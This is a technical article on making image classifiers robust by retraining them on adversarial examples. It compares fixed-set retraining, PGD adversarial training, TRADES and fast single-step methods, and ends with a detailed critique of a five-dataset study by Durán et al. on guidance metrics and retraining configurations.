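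The sample should be random within groups, such as types of sign. The team with the traffic-sign classifier might have 20,000 adversarial images, half of them speed limit signs because these are common in its data. A plain random sample would have the same imbalance. Drawing 50 images from each of the 43 types gives 2,150 images and ensures that rare signs are included. The team can also balance the sample across the attacks that produced the images, and it should use every original once before taking a second altered version of any of them.

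A metric is more useful when people must label the images and failures are rare. If a camera has recorded 100,000 unlabelled signs and the network misclassifies 1% of them, 200 random signs will contain about two failures. Labelling 200 signs chosen by DeepGini would probably reveal many more, which helps a team that wants to know what goes wrong. Before retraining, the team should add random images to those failures so that the new data are not all borderline cases.

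First-order loss is the strongest candidate for improving on random selection of adversarial inputs, since it uses the known label and requires only one gradient evaluation per image. A team that wants to try it can retrain several networks on random samples and several on samples of the same size chosen by first-order loss, then run new attacks against each network using validation images. If the average results of the two groups differ by no more than the usual variation between networks retrained on random samples, the results don't justify using the metric.

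## Retraining the network

Once a team has chosen its adversarial inputs, it has to decide which weights to start from, which images to train on, and whether to keep the same adversarial inputs throughout or generate new ones as the weights change. The last decision has the largest effect on what the network learns to resist.

### Three configurations

Durán et al. distinguish three configurations:

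| Configuration | Starting weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial retraining (OAR) | Random | Original and adversarial images |
| Adversarial retraining (AR) | Existing network | Original and adversarial images |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (AF) | Existing network | Adversarial images only |

The "one-step" in the first name has nothing to do with single-step attacks such as FGSM.

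Training from scratch means the new network does not start with the patterns the old one relied on. It requires a full training run and is likely to cause negative flips, since changing the random seed alone produces some. The stored adversarial inputs are also less suited to the new network, because they come from attacks on the old network's weights.

A network that starts from the existing weights already classifies ordinary images well, so it usually needs fewer passes through the data. The original images in the mixture help it keep that accuracy. Durán et al. suggest that the starting weights also bias the network towards the original training set, which may be why this configuration does not worsen accuracy on ordinary images.

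Training the existing network on adversarial images alone takes the least computation, and it is the only option for a team that no longer has the original data, but it can make the network forget what it learned earlier. Suppose the repair set contains only altered stop signs, all labelled "stop". The network could reduce its loss to almost zero by classifying every picture as "stop", because the set contains no counterexamples. A real repair set covers more classes, but the network can still forget those that are rare or missing. Durán et al. found the results of this configuration unstable, although most of the earlier studies they reviewed had used something similar. In one of those studies, each round started from the network produced by the previous round, so forgetting could accumulate.

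A network may end up somewhat less robust if it is first trained without adversarial images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained ImageNet classifiers for about 150,000 steps and added adversarial images either from the start or after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. The delay changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.2 points, but the longer delays lowered accuracy on strongly altered images by up to 4 points. Retraining a fully trained network introduces adversarial images even later than in these experiments.

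### Mixing ratio, learning rate and batch normalisation

Kurakin and colleagues also varied the number of adversarial images in each batch of 32. They generated the images with a single step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and tested the trained network with the same attack. The last column below shows results for a budget of eight brightness steps.

| Adversarial images per batch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the single-step attack |
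|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 76.1% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.9% |

Four adversarial images in a batch of 32 were enough for most of the gain in resistance. Going from 16 to 32 brought no further gain and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points. Kurakin and colleagues also gave each adversarial image a weight of 0.3 in the loss, compared with 1 for each clean image. With 16 images of each kind, the adversarial ones carried 4.8 / 20.8 = 23% of the total weight. A team that copies the even split but weights all images equally raises that share to 50%.

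The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Engineers usually start training with a high rate and lower it later. If they retrain an existing network at the initial high rate, the weights can move far from their old values, and much of the benefit of the earlier training is lost. At a very low rate, the weights may hardly move and the errors may remain. Durán et al. used the same settings for the original and the retrained networks, so their comparison does not show the effect of a lower rate. A team can try two or three rates and compare the retrained networks' robust accuracy and negative flips on validation images.

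Batch normalisation causes a less obvious kind of forgetting. During training, many CNNs rescale a layer's outputs using the mean and variance of the current batch. They also keep running averages of both, which they use after training, when images may arrive one at a time. Commonly, each new average is 90% the old average and 10% the current batch's value. After 22 batches of 32 adversarial images, or 704 images in total, the original images account for only about 10% of the average (0.9²² ≈ 0.10). The network then rescales original images using averages that come mostly from adversarial ones, and it can misclassify the original images even if its other weights have barely changed.

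Kurakin and colleagues found it important to include both ordinary and adversarial images in each training batch. Shuffling a mixed training set does this, but sorting it by a guidance metric may group the adversarial images at the front. A team with only adversarial images can freeze the running averages and use them during retraining as well.

### A fixed set or new inputs at every step

In all three configurations, the adversarial inputs stay the same while the weights change. The linear classifier from the first section shows why this matters. Its 784 weights were all 0.05 or −0.05, and changing every pixel in a picture of a seven by 0.1 in the worst direction lowered the total by 3.92, more than the picture's margin of 3.0.

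Suppose a team stores the altered picture and retrains, and this reverses the sign of 196 weights but leaves the margin of the original picture at 3.0. The stored changes now lower the total at 588 pixels and raise it at 196. The net reduction is (588 − 196) × 0.005 = 1.96, so the total is 3.0 − 1.96 = 1.04 and the classifier labels the stored picture correctly. A new attack on the retrained weights still lowers the total by 3.92, as much as before retraining, and flips the label.

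Adversarial training avoids this by attacking the current weights at every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, S for the set of changes within the budget and E for the average over images. The inner problem is to find the change δ that makes the loss for each image as high as possible, which is what an attack tries to do. The outer problem is to find weights that keep this highest loss low. Retraining on a fixed set has no inner problem, because an earlier attack on the old weights has already supplied each δ, which stays constant during training.

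The two loops differ mainly in where the attack stands:

```
RETRAINING ON A FIXED SET
A = attack(old_weights, selected_images)      # once
weights = old_weights                         # or random
repeat for each pass through the data:
    for each batch in shuffle(originals + A):
        weights = weights - rate * gradient(loss(weights, batch))

ADVERSARIAL TRAINING
weights = random                              # or old_weights
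repeat for each pass through the data:
    for each batch in shuffle(originals):
        altered = attack(weights, batch)      # at every step
        weights = weights - rate * gradient(loss(weights, altered))
```

Mądry and colleagues attacked with PGD, using seven steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest possible loss, so they checked how far short it might fall. For five images from each dataset, they started the search from 100,000 random points within the budget. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. This suggests that one search usually does about as well as many, at least among attacks that use the gradient.

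The weight update also has a theoretical justification in Danskin's theorem. Under certain conditions, the gradient at the worst altered image gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Networks with ReLU violate those conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but Mądry and colleagues still observed that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

Their results also show that accuracy depends heavily on which network an attack targets. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 86.0% of images altered by seven-step PGD against a copy trained only on ordinary images. When the same attack targeted the adversarially trained network itself, accuracy was 50.0%. A tester's stored inputs resemble the first set, since they come from attacks on a network trained without defences. The comparison does not measure how well fixed-set retraining works,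 because this network had undergone full adversarial training, but it shows that a network can classify most images from an attack on another network correctly and still misclassify half of those from a new attack on itself.

A team can also repeat the testing cycle by attacking the retrained network, adding the new failures to the training data and retraining again. Each round replaces some outdated inputs. With enough rounds, this approaches adversarial training, which generates new inputs for every batch, or about 390 times per pass through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128.

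### The cost in gradient passes

An ordinary training step needs one gradient evaluation per image. An attack with K steps adds K more, so adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

The table below assumes 50,000 original images and 5,000 stored adversarial inputs, each generated in ten steps. It also assumes 100 passes through the data when training from scratch and ten when starting from existing weights. These numbers are invented but realistic for small images.

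| Method | Gradient passes | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training from scratch | 5 million | 1 |
| From scratch on the fixed mixture | 5.55 million | 1.11 |
| Existing weights, fixed mixture | 0.6 million | 0.12 |
| Existing weights, stored adversarial inputs only | 0.1 million | 0.02 |
| Adversarial training from scratch, ten steps | 55 million | 11 |
| Adversarial training from existing weights, ten steps | 5.5 million | 1.1 |

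Adversarial training can start from an existing network instead of random weights. Ten passes take about as much computation as the original training did, which many teams could manage. Whether ten passes are enough depends on the network and the budget, and the team can find out by attacking the network after each pass.

### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

Training for robustness usually lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of ordinary images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues saw a drop of only 0.8 points on ImageNet, but they trained against a much weaker attack. They also note that adversarial training had sometimes raised clean accuracy on small datasets, possibly because it limits overfitting.

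The size of the network also affects whether retraining works. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size. A team with a compact network for a car or a phone may therefore need a larger one for adversarial training to work.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any alteration. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that are close enough to a class boundary for an attack to push them across. The network with 87.3% clean accuracy had a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so its natural error was 12.7% and its measured boundary error was 41.5%.

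The paper's training method, TRADES, has a loss with one term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image x. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the class probabilities for x with those for an altered image x′ within the budget. The divergence sums p ln(p/q) over the classes, where p is the probability for x and q the probability for x′, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The weight β sets the importance of stable predictions relative to correct ones on unaltered images.

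Suppose there are two classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for the unaltered image and 0.6 for the altered one. Network B gives it 0.7 and 0.6.

| | Cross-entropy | KL | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Network B | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Network A has the lower loss at β = 1, and network B has the lower loss at β = 6, although B is less confident on the unaltered image and no better on the altered one. Under the loss of Mądry and colleagues, the two networks score the same, since both give the correct label a probability of 0.6 on the altered image. A high β therefore makes the network more stable partly by making it less confident, and some ordinary images near a boundary will be misclassified.

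To find x′, TRADES runs PGD on the KL term instead of the cross-entropy. The search has to start from a slightly changed copy of x, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a method for adversarial training with less computation, runs TRADES with ten steps and β = 6 on CIFAR-10, following the recommendation of TRADES's inventors.

The two objectives are closely related. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proves that, for β of at least 1, the TRADES objective is never smaller than that of Mądry and colleagues and never more than 1 + 2β times as large. If a network could reduce one to zero, the other would be zero too. However, the proof requires a measure of error that obeys the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not, and the upper bound is loose, allowing a 13-fold difference at β = 6. In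 practice, neither objective gets near zero, and β determines how the network divides the remaining error.

### Label leaking and single-step attacks

Early adversarial training used single-step attacks because they required little computation, but it produced misleading results. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on inputs made with FGSM, a single-step attack, and tested it with the same attack. The network correctly classified 76.6% of the ordinary images and 88.7% of the images altered by eight brightness steps, so the attack had made the images easier to classify.

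They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes and always applies them in the same simple way, so the altered image contains a trace of the label that the network can learn to recognise. When they trained and tested with the single step towards the least likely class, which does not use the correct label, the figures were 77.3% and 73.4%. The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their changes are less predictable.

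*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation, because its networks showed the effect even when the attack had no access to the true labels. It attributes the effect instead to the gradients at the original and altered images, which became slightly negatively correlated for small budgets, so a step that should have raised the loss lowered it. Hiding the label from the attack may therefore not be enough to prevent the effect.

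Higher accuracy under attack than on ordinary images is the sign of label leaking. Testers should also check for it after fixed-set retraining, because a repair set made entirely with FGSM contains the same regular pattern.

The other misleading result had no such obvious sign. The ImageNet networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained on single-step inputs resisted every single-step attack they tried, with accuracy of about 74% at a budget of eight brightness levels. Under an iterated attack towards the least likely class, accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training. Under BIM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the network without it, at 23.5% against 26.4%. A tester who runs only FGSM cannot see this problem, because it shows up as a large gap between accuracy under single-step and iterated attacks.

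Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated attacks and gained nothing from it. Mądry and colleagues succeeded a year later on much smaller images and attributed their success to using a strong attack and a sufficiently large network.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived single-step training by starting FGSM from a random point within the perturbation budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. They also sped up training with general methods, such as lower numerical precision and a learning rate that rises and then falls.

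| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free" training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

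Wong and colleagues conclude that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This is true when their result is compared with the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for a different network under a weaker attack. In Wong and colleagues' own table, however, PGD training is 4.6 points better than the best FGSM version.

The two zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting. During single-step training, the network suddenly learns to resist the single-step attack but not others, and its accuracy under PGD collapses. The collapse does not show in clean accuracy, where the collapsed networks have two of the three highest values in the table. Wong and colleagues detect it by periodically running PGD on a batch of training images. If accuracy on that batch suddenly drops, the team can stop training and go back to the previous weights.

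A random start mostly delays the collapse rather than preventing it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) observed the collapse around the 20th pass through CIFAR-10 without a random start and around the 70th with one. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that random starts also fail at larger budgets. It also tested Wong and colleagues' suggestion that random starts help by making the training inputs more varied. Its modified version of PGD training reached 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for the usual version, and it concluded that variety was not crucial. It argues instead that a random start helps by making the total change shorter on average, because the gradient predicts the loss better over short distances.

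*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) removed the random start and instead trained on PGD inputs for a few batches whenever a collapse appeared. The network collapsed and recovered several times but still ended up robust. A team that uses single-step training can add this safeguard with little extra computation, since it trains on PGD inputs only when the check on a training batch fails.

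### Robust overfitting

PGD training has a slower problem called robust overfitting, in which performance on adversarial versions of held-out images worsens while the loss on adversarial versions of the training images keeps falling. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust error, the share of test images misclassified under PGD, throughout training. Robust error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate, at the 100th pass, and then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the adversarial training loss continued to fall.

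"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" reports that, on every dataset tested, robust error reached its lowest value partway through adversarial training and then rose. Under L∞ budgets, it rose from its best value to its final one by 6.6 percentage points on the house-number dataset SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet. This rarely happens in ordinary training, so engineers who are used to training for as long as possible can lose much of the robustness gained earlier.

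Stopping training early was the most reliable remedy for overfitting. Rice and colleagues also tested penalties on large weights and several ways of altering or mixing the training images, but none did significantly better than early stopping by itself. Adding unlabelled images sometimes produced a better network at selected points in training, but the results varied widely. Reducing the learning rate more smoothly led to the same overfitting, and the best result was worse.

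Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. The published robust error for TRADES was 43.4%, which researchers had taken as a clear improvement over PGD training. But plain PGD training reached 43.2% when stopped at its best point. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Much of its apparent advantage came from comparing a network stopped early with one trained for longer. Both best values are slightly too low, because the researchers chose the stopping point using the test set. A team can avoid this bias by choosing the stopping point with adversarial versions of validation images.

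Robust overfitting began soon after the learning rate dropped, so a team that retrains an existing network at a low rate to protect the old weights may see it early. The team can detect it by checking robust accuracy on validation images after every pass, which takes little computation compared with the training itself.

### Newer remedies and cheaper training

Most research on these failures since 2020 has aimed to make single-step training safe. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several approaches. N-FGSM uses stronger starting noise and no longer clips the result to the budget, FGSM-MEP chooses the starting point with information from earlier passes, and GradAlign keeps the gradients at the ordinary and altered images similar. According to the paper, the research behind these methods does not adequately explain why the collapse happens.

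Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, traces this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, to abnormal adversarial examples. These are training images that the attack alters to raise the loss but that lower it instead. Training on them distorts the class boundary, which produces more of them. With a budget of 16/255, single-step training with a random start collapsed at the ninth pass, and the number of these images was closely tied to the collapse. Counting them could therefore be another check during training, and Lin reports that suppressing them prevents the collapse.

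Lin also found that the collapsed network relies on shortcuts that defeat the single-step attack without making the network robust, and disrupted these shortcuts by perturbing the weights during training. Lin argues in the thesis that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all occur because the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly. If so, one remedy could work against all three, but early stopping and a multi-step check are still simpler to apply. *SORA*, from June 2026, uses second-order attacks, which account for how the gradient changes, to improve fast training.

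In *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, Pham, Ho and Doan (2025) first train CNNs on ordinary images, then continue from those weights with a loss that combines ordinary images, adversarial images and a penalty on large weights. This is close to adversarial retraining from existing weights. They report that the drop in accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.93% to 0.00%. By comparison, the networks of Mądry and colleagues lost about 40 points under PGD, and those of Wong and colleagues more than 30. A drop of zero is more likely to come from a weak attack or a masked gradient than from a network that no permitted change can fool. Only stronger attacks on the same networks could show which explanation is right.

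"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, also saves time, but does so by using a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. Each backward pass therefore updates both the attack and the network. The method repeats each batch several times to give the attack enough steps, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data. It therefore needs the same total number of backward passes as ordinary training, whereas single-step training needs twice as many as ordinary training for each pass through the data.

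Much of the reduction in training time has come from general techniques for fast training, which don't change the attack. Mądry and colleagues needed 4,966 minutes to train their CIFAR-10 network, while Wong and colleagues used these techniques to train one with seven-step PGD in 69 minutes. Replacing PGD with FGSM reduced this to 12 minutes. The first comparison involves different network designs, but it suggests that a team should try these techniques before it weakens the attack.

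PGD is often fast enough for adversarial training on small images. Suppose the team with the traffic-sign classifier has 35,000 training images and a computer that performs 2,000 gradient passes per second. Ten passes of adversarial training from the existing weights, with ten attack steps, take 32 minutes. Retraining for ten passes on the same images plus 2,150 stored adversarial inputs takes a little over three minutes, including the time to generate them. Adversarial training takes about half an hour longer but trains the network against its current weaknesses, so this team has little reason to rely on a fixed set unless it must retrain very often.

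## A complete test-and-retrain study on five datasets

Durán et al. combined attacks, guidance metrics and retraining configurations in a single experiment. They recommend starting from the original network's weights, retraining on a mixture of original and adversarial images, and prioritizing the images the network is least certain about. Their published figures are detailed enough for readers to check how much each choice contributes.

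### Design

The experiment used five datasets, with a small CNN for each. The networks had between 234 neurons (MNIST) and 1,259 (traffic signs).

| Dataset | Classes | Layers | Original training images | Adversarial training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 9 | 31,366 | 3,921 | 3,923 |
| Intel (natural scenes) | 6 | 7 | 11,224 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
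| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8 | 41,999 | 6,000 | 6,001 |
| MNIST | 10 | 4 | 48,999 | 6,999 | 7,001 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 5 | 48,999 | 6,999 | 7,001 |

For each dataset, Durán et al. proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network on the original training images.
2. Attack some of the training images and all of the test images. FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner each alter a third of the images in each group.
3. Rank the training images in six orders: by neuron coverage, LSA, DSA, DeepGini, entropy and at random.
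4. Retrain on about the first 5% of the ranking, then on the first 10%, and so on up to the whole set, going back to the initial weights each time.
5. Measure the accuracy of all 20 retrained networks on a mixed test set, which contains every test image once unaltered and once altered, and report the best.

They repeated steps 4 and 5 for three configurations: random weights with the mixture, original weights with the mixture, and original weights with adversarial images only. In total, they retrained 5 × 3 × 6 × 20 = 1,800 networks.

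### Accuracy, data and time

The table below shows accuracy on the mixed test set for the recommended configuration, which uses the original weights and the mixture. The last column gives the share of the training mixture that the best network used.

| Dataset | Before retraining | Random order | Best order | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 84.8% | 94.0% | 96.1% (entropy) | 35% |
| Intel | 68.7% | 73.8% | 74.0% (entropy) | 74% |
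| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 64.1% | 66.0% (DSA) | 30% |
| MNIST | 97.7% | 98.7% | 99.2% (DeepGini) | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.4% | 89.2% | 90.9% (DSA and entropy) | 40% and 75% |

Random order produced most of the improvement on every dataset, from two thirds on MNIST to nearly all of it on Intel. However, its best networks needed more data, using between 60% and 100% of the mixture.

The metrics took very different amounts of time to compute. DeepGini and entropy took less than 50 seconds on every dataset, LSA took one to nine minutes, and DSA took two to 39 minutes. Neuron coverage took 71 minutes on the Intel scenes and almost seven hours on CIFAR-10, although Durán et al. suspect that this was partly due to the library they used.

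The three configurations were close together when each was represented by its best order:

| Dataset | Random weights, mixture | Original weights, mixture | Original weights, adversarial only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 97.5% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Intel | 75.6% | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.7% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

### The recommendation

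Durán et al. recommend retraining from the original weights on the mixture, which came close to the accuracy of training from scratch with fewer images. To guide the retraining, they prefer uncertainty metrics, especially entropy, and advise against neuron coverage. They recommend training from scratch for teams that care only about accuracy, and retraining on adversarial images alone for teams that want to use as little data as possible. They also doubt that computing a metric is worthwhile on a small dataset such as Intel's. They present the recommended combination as a contribution to green AI, the effort to reduce the computation used in AI research and development.

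The case for the mixture over adversarial images alone is weaker than they suggest. They state that the adversarial-only configuration had the lowest accuracies, but its best result was slightly higher than the mixture's on GTSRB and equal to it on Fashion-MNIST. Among the 30 pairs of results obtained by comparing the two configurations order by order, the adversarial-only networks did better in 12 and equally well in three, with at most 6,999 training images. On GTSRB, 2,850 adversarial images chosen by DeepGini gave 96.1% accuracy, the same as 12,250 images from the mixture chosen by entropy.

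The adversarial-only configuration is unstable, which is a reason to discount some of these wins, because taking the best of 20 results favours an erratic curve over a smooth one with the same average.

Training from scratch did not always need more data than the recommended configuration. On MNIST, it reached 99.2% with 11,200 images, compared with 14,000 for that configuration.

### Relative gains and near-ties

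In their conclusions, Durán et al. report accuracy improvements of up to 13.3% on GTSRB, 7.7% on Intel, 14.4% on CIFAR-10, 1.5% on MNIST and 9.0% on Fashion-MNIST. These are relative gains. On GTSRB, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 96.1%, which is 11.3 percentage points. The other gains are 5.3 points on Intel, 8.3 on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on MNIST and 7.5 on Fashion-MNIST.

They credit all five gains to the recommended configuration guided by uncertainty metrics, but the CIFAR-10 figure comes from DSA, a surprise metric. The better of the two uncertainty metrics on CIFAR-10 was DeepGini, with 65.2%, a gain of 7.5 points.

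The claim that uncertainty metrics produced the best accuracy in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and configuration depends on counting ties. DeepGini or entropy won eight outright and tied exactly with DSA in one. In the other two, DSA was ahead by 0.1 points, which Durán et al. treated as a draw. All eight outright wins came from GTSRB, Intel and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the winners were LSA, DSA and random order.

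Two of the six orders use uncertainty, so they would win five of the 15 cases on average if the order made no difference. They would win eight or more about 9% of the time if the cases were independent, but the cases are not independent because each dataset appears in three of them.

A direct comparison with random order supports entropy more strongly. Entropy did better in 14 of the 15 cases, which is unlikely to be luck. The exception was retraining with only adversarial images on CIFAR-10, where random order was ahead by 1.7 points. Entropy's average advantage was only 0.3 points, though, and it was 0.2 points or less in half of the cases.

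### How much of the difference is noise

Intel's test set has 6,000 images, so at an accuracy of 74% the 95% margin of error is about 1.1 points either way. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because the 6,000 images are two versions each of 3,000 photographs. In the recommended configuration, entropy was 0.2 points, or 12 images, ahead of random order on Intel.

Two networks tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than this margin suggests, because many of their errors coincide. But a lead of 12 images would be statistically significant only if no more than about 37 images were classified correctly by just one of the networks. Separately retrained networks with 74% accuracy are likely to differ on many more. Durán et al. do not report how many images the networks differed on.

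Retraining adds a second source of variation, and the published results allow a rough estimate of its size. When a network is retrained on the whole set, the choice of metric can affect only the order of the images. On the traffic signs, retraining from the original weights on all 3,921 adversarial images produced 96.2% in DSA order and 95.2% in neuron coverage order. That one-point gap can only come from the order or from chance.

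The variation was larger on CIFAR-10. With the original weights and the complete mixture, LSA order gave 65.3%. Neuron coverage order never exceeded 63.6% at any size, including the complete mixture. This difference of at least 1.7 points between two networks trained on identical images is nearly as large as DSA's 1.9-point margin over random order. Averaging several runs with different random seeds would separate a real advantage from this kind of variation, but Durán et al. report no repeated runs.

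In a 2022 preprint of an earlier version of the study, Durán et al. tested four orders (LSA, DSA, neuron coverage and random) on GTSRB and Intel, using only FGSM. Surprise metrics were best in five of the six cases, and Durán et al. recommended them. Among the same four orders on the same datasets in 2023, surprise metrics were best in four cases and random order in two. The same order was best in both versions in only one of the six cases. After retraining only on adversarial Intel images, DSA was the best order in 2022, 1.8 points ahead of random order, and the worst in 2023, 1.7 points behind it. The two versions used different attacks, so this is not an exact replication, but a team's own attacks would probably differ too.

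### Why entropy may have helped on traffic signs

Entropy's clearest success was on GTSRB, where it beat random order by 2.1 points in the recommended configuration, well beyond the sampling error of about half a point. Durán et al. say uncertainty metrics succeed because they pick images that the network classifies with low confidence.

A simpler explanation is that entropy may have improved the score by changing the ratio of adversarial to original images. Adversarial images make up 11% of the complete GTSRB mixture but half of the mixed test set. If the network is less certain about altered images than about its original training images, entropy will rank many of them near the top. The 12,250 highest-ranked images might then include all 3,921 adversarial ones, which would raise their share from 11% to 32%. A random sample with the same ratio might do equally well.

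The results for adversarial images alone fit this explanation. In random order, they gave 95.7% on the traffic signs, 1.7 points more than the mixture in random order. Testing the explanation would require knowing how many adversarial images each selection contained, which Durán et al. do not report.

The preprint shows that retraining on only the top-ranked images can reduce a model's accuracy. On GTSRB, with the original weights and the first 5,000 of 36,366 images, ordering by neuron coverage reduced accuracy from 58.9% to 40.0%, while random ordering raised it to 82.0%.

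### The best of 20 networks

Durán et al. kept the network, out of 20 for each order, that was most accurate on the mixed test set. They took the published scores from the same test set, so part of each score is luck. If 20 networks all had a true accuracy of 73% and their measured accuracies varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would score about 73.9% on average.

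All the orders had the same advantage, so this does not by itself explain why one beat another. But it inflates the gains over the original network, which had only one attempt. Separate validation images would have avoided the problem, and enough were available. The training and test sets contain 48,000 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 original images and 56,000 of MNIST's 70,000. Durán et al. do not explain how they used the rest.

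The selection also affects the figures for data use, which give the share of the data at which accuracy peaked. Once a curve has flattened, a few images can move its peak from 30% of the data to 75%. Durán et al. note that on Fashion-MNIST, using 30% or more of the data gave a gain similar to the one at 75%. A more stable measure would be the smallest share of the data that brings accuracy within, say, half a percentage point of the accuracy with all of it.

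A team that follows the recommendation does not know in advance where the peak will be. Trying all 20 sizes, from 5% to 100%, takes as much training as 10.5 runs on the complete mixture. Most of the promised saving in computation would disappear unless the team could choose the size another way, for instance by stopping when validation accuracy no longer rises.

### Attacks that mostly failed

The accuracies before retraining indicate that the attacks were weak. On MNIST, the original network misclassified 2.3% of the 14,002 images in the mixed test set, or about 322. Even if all of these errors were on altered images, the attacks succeeded on fewer than 5% of the altered digits. By the same calculation, they succeeded on at most 30% of the altered traffic signs and 33% of the altered Fashion-MNIST pictures. The networks therefore still classified most of the altered images in these three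 datasets correctly, so those images were not adversarial inputs.

This is surprising because one of the attacks was Carlini-Wagner, which succeeded on every image in its original experiments. If it had done so here, it would have caused errors on a third of the altered images, or a sixth of the mixed test set. Accuracy before retraining would then have been at most 83.3%, but it was higher on all three datasets.

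In the preprint, FGSM alone reduced accuracy on the mixed test set to 58.9% on GTSRB and 47.7% on Intel. The 2023 results include two usually stronger attacks, so accuracy should have been lower, but it rose to 84.8% and 68.7%. A smaller perturbation budget, fewer attack steps or differently trained networks could explain the increase. Durán et al. do not state the norm, the budget or the number of steps, so the robustness requirement the networks were supposed to meet is unknown.

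The weak attacks also explain why the relative gains shrank between the two versions. The preprint reported a relative gain of 61.8% on GTSRB, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 95.3%. In the 2023 version, the final accuracy was slightly higher, but the starting accuracy was much higher.

### Why the mixed score is not robust accuracy

Accuracy on the mixed test set is the average of accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy on altered ones. The 66.0% on CIFAR-10 could mean 66% on both, or 80% on unaltered images and 52% on altered ones. A team that needs at least 75% accuracy on unaltered images could not tell from this figure whether the network is acceptable.

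The average also does not show what caused the improvement. Retraining from the original weights gives a network more training on ordinary images, which may raise its clean accuracy even without adversarial images. The experiment had no control network retrained for equally long on only the original images, so it could not isolate the effect of the adversarial images.

Robust accuracy requires the network to classify both versions of a test image correctly. If the mixed accuracy is M, the share of images that meet this requirement is between 2M − 1 and M. The share is lowest when every error falls on a different image, and highest when the network gets either both versions of an image right or both wrong. For CIFAR-10, the range is 15.4% to 57.7% before retraining and 32.0% to 66.0% afterwards. Because these ranges overlap, the mixed scores alone do not prove that the share rose.

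The true robust accuracy can be lower still, because the altered test images appear to come from attacks on the original network rather than on the retrained ones. Durán et al. describe generating the images in the first step, before any retraining, and then testing every retrained network on the same fixed set.

### The cost of generating adversarial images

Durán et al. conclude that guidance metrics lead to "fewer adversarial inputs created", and their abstract makes a similar claim. The experiment does not support this, because they ranked the images after generating them. On CIFAR-10, a team that retrained on only 30% of the mixture would still have had to generate all 6,000 adversarial training images first.

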